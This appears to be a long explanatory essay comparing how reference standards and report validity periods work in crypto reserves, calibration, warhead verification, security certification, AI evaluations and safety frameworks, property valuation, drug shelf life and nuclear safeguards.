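Since 2023, some exchanges have filled the most obvious gap by comparing their coins with what they owe customers. In its 36th report, announced in June, Bybit (2026) said it held 108% of the bitcoin it owed users on 27 May. In its 41st, Bybit (2026) gave a figure of 102% at 06:00 UTC on 27 October and said its reserves exceeded what it owed users for all 50 assets covered. The security firm Hacken verified both reports.

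This is an improvement, because a count of coins means little without a count of what the exchange owes. But it would not expose the Monday loan. The lender is not a customer, so the exchange in the example would report 100,000 coins against 100,000 owed to users, a ratio of 100%. To catch the loan, an assessor would have to examine everything the exchange owes, as an auditor of full accounts does. Frequent reports make the trick harder work, but an exchange that knows the date of each count can still prepare for it.

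Bybit calls the report an "audit" in its November headline. The investor education office of the SEC, the US securities regulator, cautions that such reports are no substitute for audits by registered firms under PCAOB standards.

Binance, another large exchange, lets customers check the backing of their own holdings using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for verifying a statement without revealing the data behind it. After a reported theft of $6.3 billion, it published a new snapshot showing full backing for ten cryptocurrencies, according to Business Today's *Binance says 10 major cryptocurrencies are 100% backed*. Customers could not have predicted the theft from earlier snapshots, however accurate those were.

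Protos' *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (2026) found that Crypto.com had published only one platform-wide report, in December 2022. Mazars, the accounting firm that did the work, suspended all its crypto business a week later. Crypto.com's website still claims that it fully backs all customer assets, but a count from 2022 is little evidence of that now.

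## What is the unseen object compared with?

A count of an exchange's coins meant little until someone compared it with what the exchange owed. Every assessor needs something to compare the object with, and people often call it a "reference standard". In accounting, a standard is a document containing criteria, such as the rules a company's accounts must follow, while in calibration it is an object or value of known quality, such as a steel block whose length a laboratory has measured precisely.

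Written criteria can be vague, lenient or out of date, and a reference object can be worn or fake. An assessor who can examine the audited object directly has some chance of noticing these problems. An assessor who has only the comparison will probably repeat any error in the criteria or reference object.

### Calibration

Even if the valuer visits the flat and measures it with a laser, her figure for the floor area depends on a series of comparisons that she never sees. In an outline by NIST, the US national measurement institute, an instrument company sends its reference instrument to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report on the result and its uncertainty. The company keeps a working standard consistent with that instrument and uses that standard to calibrate the lasers it sells. Customers send their lasers back for recalibration after a suitable interval.

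A measurement is "traceable" if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. If the errors are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. With uncertainties of 0.1 mm at NIST, 0.5 mm at the company and 2 mm in the laser, the total is √(0.01 + 0.25 + 4), or about 2.1 mm. In a flat measuring 8 metres by 7.5, an error of that size in both dimensions could change the measured area by about 0.032 square metres, worth roughly £160 at £5,000 per square metre.

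The valuer can ignore an error that small, but traceability won't help her if she points the laser at a wardrobe instead of the wall. NIST's policy on traceability states that it does not guarantee fitness for purpose. The provider of a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must judge that claim. A NIST number on a certificate is not evidence that another organisation's measurement is traceable (NIST, 2019).

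Laboratories that follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration, must also state in every report that the results relate only to the items tested, calibrated or sampled (PJLA, *Reporting Results*, 2024). Without this statement, a reader might take a test of one kettle as approval of the whole batch. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* deals with a laboratory that left the statement out because it had already given the product's serial number. The answer is that the serial number is not enough, and that the statement is required even if the customer agrees in writing to omit it.

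Manufacturers often want a result to cover models the laboratory did not test. A2LA, a US accreditation body, describes customers who ask laboratories to add model numbers to a report, sometimes years after the test, because the hardware is supposedly identical and only the label or firmware differs. A laboratory may list these model numbers in an annex marked as information from the customer, ideally before it issues the report, but it must not say that its results apply to them. A2LA leaves it to the manufacturer or a certification body to judge whether the differences matter.

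Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a similar restriction for AI. A finding about one version of a language model would need a fresh review when the developer deploys an updated version, and would not extend to a whole model family or brand. The rule is sensible but harder to apply than in a laboratory, where the tester has the kettle on the bench and can check its serial number.

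### Warheads behind a screen

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads each. Inspectors have to confirm that each sealed container holds a real warhead, but the owner will not let them learn how the warhead works. They could check the contents against written criteria, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a country could pass that test with a lump of plutonium that had never been in a weapon.

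The template method compares each container's contents with a reference warhead that the two sides have agreed on. A detector records that warhead's radiation signature, the pattern of radiation that it emits or lets through. The inspectors then measure each container in the same way. Electronics known as an information barrier hide the signatures and show only whether they match.

The inspectors still have to trust that the electronics neither leak the secret nor give a false result. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret signature at all. Neutrons pass through the warhead into an array of detectors, which the owner has secretly preloaded with counts. If the agreed total is 1,000 and the reference warhead lets 300 neutrons through to a particular detector, the owner preloads that detector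 with 700. If the next warhead is identical, every detector finishes at about 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 through gives 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the inspectors would notice an excess of 150.

The owner might try to preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the reference and which on the submitted item. An owner who has prepared one set for the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection. The chance of escaping detection in all of five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

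But all of this tests only whether two objects are alike:

| | Submitted item is genuine | Submitted item is a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Reference is genuine | Match | No match |
| Reference is the same kind of fake | No match | Match |

If the owner supplies a fake reference and 100 identical fakes, the inspectors will see 100 perfect matches, however precise their detectors are. They need separate evidence that the reference is genuine, and the best available may be an argument about motives. A country is unlikely to defend itself with dummies, so the inspectors could pick a missile at random from those ready for use and take a warhead from it. If 10% of a large force were dummies anyway, a single pick would have a 10% chance of being a dummy, but three picks would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being dummies. After choosing a reference, the inspectors would have to keep it under seal,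 because the owner could swap it later.

An AI evaluator might report that a new checkpoint refuses dangerous requests as often as the previous one. This is reassuring only if there is good evidence that the previous checkpoint was safe.

### Security targets

Computer security has one of the most precise systems of written criteria. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, the vendor supplies a "security target". This document lists the parts of the product under evaluation, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about where and how people will use it, and the security functions it must have. A laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate, which usually has an expiry date.

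The vendor could choose an easy target. To limit this, governments and industry groups publish "protection profiles", ready-made sets of requirements for a type of product. Even so, a certificate can mislead a buyer who hasn't read the assumptions. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate against a profile written on the assumption that users would be well managed and not hostile. A company that planned to let strangers connect to its computers would have learned little from the certificate.

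The conclusion also depends on how strong an attacker the laboratory assumed. In version 3.1 of the evaluation manual, evaluators give an attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), using specialised equipment (4), with easy access to the product (1) and only public information (0). The total is 15 points, which counts as "moderate". A product with this weakness could still be judged resistant to "enhanced-basic" attackers, who can carry out attacks of up to 13 points, but not to moderate ones.

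The AI evaluator who counted how many of a thousand requests for malicious software a model refused could use a similar scale. If he typed each request once in plain English, he tested the model against something like a curious customer, and his results don't show how it would hold up against a skilled attacker who had a month to work on it.

### The developer's own safety framework

AI developers, like smart card vendors, often write the document that others judge them against. One such document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's policy for detecting dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models and responding to any it finds. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes third-party assessments that support the risk assessments in these frameworks, for example by confirming the developer's own evaluations.

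*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and they measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Developers could fairly point out that nuclear power has had decades to refine its practices. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to the youth of the field.

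For an assessor, the vague wording is a bigger problem than the low scores. She can check whether a developer kept a promise to pause when a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but she will struggle to find a breach if the developer said only that it "may consider" pausing when risks become "severe". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used such discretionary language for important decisions. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, so their criteria could loosen whenever the rest of the industry became less careful.

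Legislators have nonetheless started to rely on these frameworks. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines gives developers some reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a developer's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the developer's own policies, and to be able to define the criteria themselves. This would make it harder for a developer to pass by setting itself easy criteria, but outside criteria are still underdeveloped. Illinois will require annual third-party audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues note that many American bills in this area acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI.

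### AEF-1 and STREAM

Two recent standards fill part of the gap, though neither contains a criterion that an AI model could pass or fail.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which an evaluator works. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. The evaluator should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally have access to its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write AEF-1, applies it by refusing funding that depends on its results and by disclosing which model configurations it could test.

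The requirement for control matters because an evaluator can contribute a lot to a test without choosing what it measures. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues distinguish supplying such tasks from deciding what counts as harm and how to score it.

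*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Readers can use its checklist to see whether a report gives the exact model version, the number of test items, how the grading criteria were created, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. Reed and two co-authors (2025) used STREAM to examine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

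STREAM also requires a comparison, because without one readers can't tell whether a model's score of 40% on a biology test is worrying. That score is alarming if experts get 35%, but probably not if first-year students get 80%. McCaslin and colleagues complain that some developers claim scores above the human average without saying which humans they mean.

A developer could satisfy every item in STREAM with a report on a bad test, because the checklist covers only reporting. An evaluator could also have all the access and independence that AEF-1 requires and still ask the wrong questions. The two standards help a reader judge an evaluation, but someone still has to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

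### Benchmarks with wrong answers

Evaluators often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, to compare one model with another. A benchmark is a reference standard in two senses, because its scoring rules are written criteria and its answer key is a set of reference values. But no equivalent of NIST certifies the answer key, so errors in it go unnoticed until someone rechecks the problems.

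SWE-bench Verified was for a time the best-known benchmark for programming. A model receives a description of a real software fault and writes a repair, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. The set is called "Verified" because OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by paying programmers to remove bad problems. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

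That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that looked suspicious. It audited 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%) and found flaws in about 82, or 16% of the full set. Even a perfect programmer could fail all of those. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. These two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

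Epoch AI has had similar trouble with its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrections Epoch published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a benchmark written by research mathematicians can contain this many errors, evaluators should probably expect some in less prominent benchmarks too.

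In a safety test, rejecting correct answers is dangerous because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 70, but faulty scoring rejects 12 of those solutions. The evaluator reports a score of 58, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

Evaluators have a partial defence against leaked problems. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. If a model scores 80% on shared tasks and 55% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the shared ones. But private tasks can have wrong answers too, and fewer outsiders can find them.

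When someone does correct a benchmark, the old scores become hard to compare with the new ones. The hardest tier of FrontierMath had 50 problems at launch and has 43 in the corrected version. A model that solved 20 problems before, and still gets credit for the same 20, goes from 40% to 47% without having changed. Developers also alter benchmarks for their own use. When OpenAI tested its model o3 on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, it turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the scores are no longer comparable with those on the original.

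Safety frameworks change too. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, and that without a log of the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat. A model that breaches a framework in March may comply with the June version simply because the developer has raised the threshold. A report therefore has to name the version of its criteria as well as the version of the model. For the hacking tasks, the evaluator might write:

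> The evaluator tested checkpoint 14 on version 2 of the hacking benchmark, using its original scoring. The model solved 58 of 100 tasks. The developer's framework of 5 March, which was in force on the day of the test, sets the threshold at 60.

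## How long does a report stay valid, and who decides?

The evaluator who gave checkpoint 14 a score of 58 told his readers what he had tested and when. A company that finds his report six months later still has to decide whether to rely on it. Across the professions, a report's validity can end in four ways:

| What ends validity | Example | Limit | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | UK energy certificate | Ten years | The government |
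| The age of the oldest component | US environmental site assessment | 180 days for five components, a year for the rest | A federal regulator |
| A material change | Security test of a card-payment system | The next significant change | The card industry |
| Nothing stated | RICS valuation | None | Lenders and other readers |

Many rules combine two of these. A company that takes card payments, for example, must repeat its security test at least once a year and after any significant change.

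### Fixed dates

A UK energy performance certificate lasts ten years unless a newer one replaces it. Owners need a valid certificate to sell or let a home, and a buyer can check the date in seconds. The government sets the validity period. A shorter period would make millions of owners pay for assessments more often.

Suppose the owner of the flat gets a certificate in 2019. She installs a better boiler in 2021, and in 2023 she removes some damp insulation without replacing it. The 2019 certificate remains valid until 2029. She had a reason to pay for a new one after installing the boiler, which would have improved her rating, but none after removing the insulation. In December 2024, the UK government opened a consultation that asked, among other things, whether ten years was too long. With a shorter period, assessors would catch more alterations like these, but owners who had altered nothing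 would also have to pay for new certificates more often.

Security certificates need an expiry date because attackers improve. Under the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, the body that issues a certificate decides how long it is valid, normally up to five years, and needs a national authority's approval to set a longer period.

An attack can become much easier in that time. One that took an expert up to a month with specialised equipment came to 15 points on the scale for attacks. If someone publishes a script that lets a proficient attacker do the same thing in a day on an ordinary computer, the total drops to 4, with 3 points for skill and 1 for access. The smart card has not changed, but it no longer resists even the weakest class of attacker on the scale. The five-year limit is only a backstop, since the script could appear a week after the laboratory finishes. The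 scheme therefore also requires the certificate's holder to watch for new vulnerabilities and deal with them.

### The age of the oldest component

In the United States, someone who buys contaminated land can become liable for cleaning it up, even if a previous owner caused the contamination. The federal law that imposes this liability, CERCLA, protects buyers who made "all appropriate inquiries" beforehand and meet some other conditions.

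Buyers usually do this by commissioning a Phase I environmental site assessment. An environmental professional reads old records, interviews people who know the site and walks around it. She doesn't normally take soil samples, so she too reports on something she hasn't examined directly.

eCFR's *All appropriate inquiries*, the online text of the federal regulation (40 CFR 312.20), sets two time limits, both counted back from the day the buyer acquires the property. The inquiries as a whole must fall within one year before that day. Five components must fall within 180 days before it:

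1. interviews with past and present owners, operators and occupants
2. searches for environmental cleanup liens, which are claims on the property for the cost of a cleanup
3. reviews of government records
4. visual inspections of the property and its neighbours
5. the environmental professional's signed declaration

Most buyers' consultants follow ASTM's *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments* (E1527-21, 2021), a voluntary standard written to satisfy the regulation. It uses the same two limits and extends them to leases and refinancing by counting back from the transaction date.

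Suppose an environmental professional does the work over two months and dates her report 5 March. In a year without a 29 February, each component lasts until the following day:

- interviews on 10 January: 9 July
- government records on 20 January: 19 July
- site visit on 3 February: 2 August
- lien search on 12 February: 11 August
- declaration on 5 March: 1 September

The buyer can therefore rely on the full set only until 9 July. If he counts from the date on the cover, he will think he has until 1 September, 54 days too late. A purchase on 1 August would look safe because the report would be less than five months old, but it would fail one of the conditions for protection. The 54 days are the time between the assessor's first interview and her signature, so a slow assessor leaves the buyer less time to rely on the report once he receives it.

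Counting the validity period from the report date seems to have been a common mistake, according to the consultancy EA Engineering. An earlier version of the standard added to the confusion by referring to an assessment "completed" less than 180 days before the purchase. ASTM's 2021 version requires the report to give the date of each component, except for a lien search that the buyer arranges, and warns against using the report date for either limit.

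If the purchase slips to 25 July, the buyer needs only part of the assessment redone. The professional can repeat the interviews and the records review, and would sensibly sign a new declaration covering both. The February site visit still counts, as does other work less than a year old, such as research into what stood on the site decades ago.

The regulation doesn't explain the choice of components, but the choice makes sense. A tenant can move in or an agency can register a lien within months, while a 1955 map showing a petrol station won't change. The 180-day period is harder to justify, and nothing in either text suggests that anyone based it on how quickly sites become contaminated.

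A report can also become unusable before the 180 days are up. ASTM does not allow the buyer or the professional to use information from an earlier assessment if they know it is wrong, or if other information makes the error obvious. For example, a buyer may be able to rely on an inspection that found no leak in a tank next door, but not after hearing that the tank is leaking.

A later assessor can reuse information that is more than a year old if the original work met the standard and she investigates current conditions that could affect the findings. If she finds contamination, that doesn't prove the first assessor did a bad job, because ASTM wants people to judge an assessment by what was reasonable at the time.

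The 180-day rule therefore concerns the buyer's diligence. A court can use it to judge whether he looked recently enough, but the land may have changed since then, because a lorry could spill solvent on it the day after the site visit. The rule is probably good enough anyway, since he buys only once and the court has to decide only whether he was careful when he bought.

### Material changes

An industry council sets PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. The standard requires a penetration test (a tester tries to break into the company's systems) at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to infrastructure or software.

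Suppose a shop passes its test on 1 February and launches a new checkout page on 10 June. It should test again in June, even though the February test is only four months old. If it changes nothing, the February test stays valid until the following February. Testing every year covers new methods of attack and any changes the shop failed to recognise as significant.

The shop usually makes the first decision about whether a change is significant, and it also pays for the test. The standard gives guidance, and an outside assessor may later disagree. A new checkout page is easy to judge, but forty small updates over a year are harder, because none is significant alone and together they could change the system more than one large update would.

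### Valuations without an expiry date

RICS does not prescribe how long a valuation stays valid. According to its *Expiry of a valuation* (2025), a valuer must put the valuation date on the report, and the terms of engagement may set an expiry date but often don't. Lenders and other readers may have their own time limits.

The Australian Property Institute's guidance paper on disclaimers contains no reliance period either, but it suggests a condition for reports that value an unfinished building as if it were complete. Under the sample wording, the figure reflects the market on the valuation date and does not predict the market at completion. Once the building is finished, the client must ask the valuer to inspect it and confirm the figure.

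Many Australian valuers treat a valuation as valid for 90 days. The valuation firm M3 Property lets clients rely on its reports for 90 days after the valuation date, "in line with accepted industry practice", and its *Conditions of engagement* ask them to return to the firm after that. *The Life Span of a Valuation*, an article by another firm, Acumentis, adds that professional insurers have also stipulated 90 days. The period therefore limits how long the valuer and her insurer are exposed to a claim, as well as how old a figure the client should use.

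The origin of the widely used 90-day period is not entirely clear. Acumentis attributes it to the Australian Property Institute's conduct rules, but the provisions on valuations and desktop reports in the institute's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025) set no such period. They do require the valuer to disclose the inspection date and the valuation date, so a reader can work out how old the inspection and the valuation are.

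The Australian Property Institute's *Assigning Valuations* (2019), an alert to members, sets a 90-day limit for a narrower case, in which a valuer has finished a report for one client and a second client asks about the same property. The institute says the valuer generally should not reuse the first report. If she does reuse it, with the first client's written consent, she must deliver the second report within 90 days of the original inspection, and the second client may not rely on it after that.

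M3 Property counts its 90 days from the valuation date, whereas the institute counts from the inspection. The two dates are usually close together. But if a valuer inspects a house on 20 August to establish its value on 30 June, a report marked only "valid for 90 days" could expire on 28 September, counting from the valuation date, or on 18 November, counting from the inspection.

Acumentis considers 90 days only a good rule of thumb, because some markets move much faster than others. A Brisbane valuer wrote for the firm in 2025 that a three-month-old valuation of a townhouse or older flat near the city centre would already be out of date, while one of a house worth $2–5 million would still be a reliable guide. This is one valuer's impression, and he mentions that he was trying to buy a townhouse at the time. Still, a single period is unlikely to suit every market.

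Some time limits are informal. Auditors of small, self-managed pension funds in Australia need evidence of what a fund's property was worth on 30 June, the end of the financial year. SMS Magazine's *Relevant timeframe key for valuations* (2026) reports that Deanne Firth, an industry specialist, advises using comparable sales from within three months of that date, before or after. She had not seen the limit in writing, but had heard of it from people whose audits the tax office had reviewed.

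A valuer can also estimate what a property was worth on a date years in the past. The Australian Property Institute's *Levels of Property Valuation Advice* (2026) warns that uncertainty and the room for dispute grow as time passes. An old valuation made close to the relevant date can therefore be better evidence than a new one.

### Limits set by lenders

Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from US lenders, limits how old a home appraisal can be. Its *Appraisal Age and Use Requirements* (2023) requires the home to have been appraised within the 12 months before the borrower signs the mortgage note. Once the appraisal is more than four months old, the lender also needs an update.

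To update an appraisal under Fannie Mae's *Appraisal Age and Use Requirements* (2018), the appraiser looks at the outside of the property and reviews current market data to see whether the property's value has declined. If it has, the lender needs a new appraisal. If an appraisal was dated 1 February and the note was signed on 10 June, the lender would need an update, but not a second full appraisal if the market was steady.

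The appraiser checks only for a fall in value because the mortgage is for a fixed sum. If a £300,000 flat rises to £330,000, a bank that has lent £240,000 against it is safer than before. A couple dividing their property in a divorce would care just as much about a rise as a fall, so they could not safely rely on the bank's test.

Fannie Mae accepts a six-month-old valuation for an apartment block but not for a house. Its 2024 rules for apartment blocks require an update if the appraisal is more than six months old when the parties commit to the loan, and a new appraisal after 12 months.

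### Calibration

Under the ISO/IEC 17025 standard, a laboratory that calibrates a measuring instrument may not recommend on the certificate or label when to calibrate it again, unless the customer has agreed to this.

The laboratory knows more about instruments than most of its customers do, but it knows only how the instrument performed on the day of the test. Suppose it calibrates identical lasers for two valuers. One keeps hers in a padded case and uses it twice a month, while the other drops his on building sites. They may also need different accuracy, since a rough valuation can tolerate a larger error in the area than a lease that charges rent by the square metre. The right interval depends on how quickly each laser drifts and how large an error its owner can accept, and the laboratory doesn't know either of these.

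The rule leaves the decision to the customer, who has that information and will suffer from a bad measurement. It also prevents a laboratory from recommending needlessly short intervals to get more business. A customer who lacks the expertise can still ask for a recommendation, and some customers can calculate an interval from their own records of past drift.

### Periods for AI

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the most detailed time limits for reports on AI models. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other experts.

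Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU's regulator. The developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and attaches any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions closely resemble the obsolescence criteria in *Audit Cards*, except that the developer writes them about its own model.

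The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

- one of the listed conditions has occurred
- the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
- people have started to use the model in materially different ways
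- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- evaluation methods have improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier tests

Because of the last of these, a report can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A developer that found no dangerous hacking ability in January might need to revise its report in May if researchers have since found a much better way to test for it.

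If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and available actions are unchanged, the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an established reference model.

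Suppose a developer releases its most capable model on 1 February and wants to give it a web browser on 1 April. If that is a material change, the developer must complete an updated report before 1 April, and the next six-monthly update is due by 1 October. The developer can skip the October update if the model has not changed since April, although it must keep monitoring the model. It can also skip the update if it will launch a stronger model on 20 October.

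These rules suit a changing product better than a single expiry date would. Their main weakness is that the developer judges whether the model has changed and whether the change is material. The rules give an outside evaluator whose report is attached to the Model Report no separate right to declare that her findings have lapsed.

The developer must assess its safety framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think something is seriously wrong. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Commission to review the Code regularly too, perhaps every two years.

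The AI Act itself allows much longer periods for certificates from outside assessment bodies. Under Article 44, a certificate can last up to five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and up to four years for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification. The assessment body chooses the period within that maximum and can extend it after a reassessment. EU certificates for medical devices also last up to five years, so legislators seem to have carried that period over from product safety law.

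A developer that substantially modifies a certified system normally needs a new assessment, even if the certificate has not expired. A system that keeps learning after release does not need one for changes that the developer planned in advance and the original assessment covered. For software that changes often, this rule will matter more than the four- or five-year validity period.

New York City bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. A yearly limit is easy to enforce because an inspector only needs to compare two dates, but it doesn't by itself require a new audit if the vendor updates the tool in the second month.

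AIUC-1, a private certificate for companies that sell AI agents, also lasts a year, with further technical testing during that time. The company behind it arranges insurance for AI agents, and insurers have reason to want recent evidence because they pay for covered losses that an agent causes.

SB 315, the Illinois law that requires annual audits from 2028, sets when a developer's next audit is due but not how long anyone may rely on the last one. If an auditor finishes in March and the developer replaces the model in April, the developer could still be on schedule for the next audit while the public reads a report about a model the developer no longer sells.

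## Can a validity period be calculated?

Most validity periods that regulators and lenders set, such as the 180 days for American site assessments, are conventions. Drug makers, calibration laboratories and nuclear inspectors instead start from a rate of change, or from how quickly harm could follow, and calculate how long a finding stays valid.

### Drug shelf life

A drug's expiry date is a forecast about unopened boxes, based on tests of other boxes. The method comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical rules for medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004). The manufacturer stores at least three batches, measures the active ingredient at intervals and fits a line to the results. The shelf life must end before the 95% confidence limit of that line crosses the specification,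 the smallest amount of ingredient the product may contain.

Take an invented tablet that a manufacturer measures at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It starts with 100% of the labelled amount, loses 0.125 percentage points a month and must not fall below 95%. The line itself reaches 95% after 40 months. But the measurements scatter around the line by about 0.2 points, so the true slope could be steeper, and the manufacturer has to use the lower limit:

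limit after x months = 100 − 0.125x − 2.35 × 0.2 × √(1/5 + (x − 6)²/90)

Here 2.35 is the multiplier for 95% confidence with five measurements, 6 is the average month of measurement, and 90 is the sum of the measurement months' squared distances from that average. The further x is from month 6, the further the limit falls below the line. The limit reaches 95% after about 30 months, so uncertainty alone shortens the tablet's shelf life by ten months.

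If the manufacturer measures again at 18 and 24 months and finds the same trend, the extra data move the crossing to almost 36 months, even though the tablets are no more stable than before.

The calculation is not the only limit. Manufacturers also store samples in hotter conditions to speed up any decay, and the results determine how far beyond the data they may go. For a product kept at room temperature, with 12 months of data and a supporting statistical analysis, the longest shelf lives are:

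| Result in harsher storage | Longest shelf life |
|---|---|
| No significant change | 24 months |
| Significant change in the harshest conditions only | 18 months |
| Significant change in intermediate conditions too | 12 months, or less |

The hypothetical tablet could therefore get a shelf life of at most 24 months, even though the limit crosses at 30. Within the first year, the manufacturer can use the measurements to check whether a straight line fits. After that, FDA says, "No such internal check is possible", so the manufacturer has to keep testing and confirm the shelf life later.

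The calculated period can also be too long if the test batches are better than those the factory later sells. At this rate, a batch that starts at 102% of the labelled amount would take 16 months longer to reach 95% than one that starts at 100%.

ICH has now replaced these rules with a guideline called Q1. GMP-Verlag's *ICH*, a trade publisher's news page, reports that ICH adopted the final version at a meeting on 17–18 November 2026. EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* describes Q1 as a consolidated revision that supersedes the older series, including Q1E.

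### Calibration intervals

Unlike a tablet, which can't be tested after a patient swallows it, a measuring instrument can be sent back to the laboratory every year, so its owner can start with a guess at the right interval and correct it. The standard advice is *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007, revised 2022), published by ILAC and OIML, the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. One method it lists is the "staircase", in which the owner lengthens the interval after a good result and shortens it after a bad one. Another is the control chart, a plot of successive results that shows how fast the instrument drifts.

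The two valuers described earlier have identical lasers, but one keeps hers in a padded case and the other drops his on building sites. Both start with a calibration interval of 12 months and can tolerate an error of 2 mm. At the first calibration, her laser is 0.4 mm out, so she extends the interval to 18 months. His is 2.6 mm out, so he cuts it to six. If her control chart continues to show a drift of 0.4 mm a year, she could calculate that the laser will take five years to drift by 2 mm. She would be wise to have it calibrated well before then, because the chart can't be used to predict damage from a drop.

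The method shows that an interval was too long only after the instrument has failed. His laser went out of tolerance at some unknown point during the year, so all his measurements of flats from that year are now in doubt. He can accept this because the errors are a few millimetres and he can measure the flats again.

An AI evaluator would find it harder to learn this way, because the developer may replace a model before anyone has tested it twice, and one model's record may be of little use in predicting how the next will drift. If a model could help someone build a weapon, nobody should want to find out by accident that the interval was too long.

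### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors can't wait for a failure either, so they plan for the worst case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235.

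The agency then estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These estimates assume that the country has already built the necessary factories, rehearsed the process and made all the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

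The IAEA has a goal for timeliness as well as quantity. It must check a site often enough to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity at once during the year. Under the agency's guidance, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". By that rule, inspectors need to check a store of highly enriched uranium oxide every few weeks, but can leave low-enriched uranium for months. They may wait longer if the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared material or activity.

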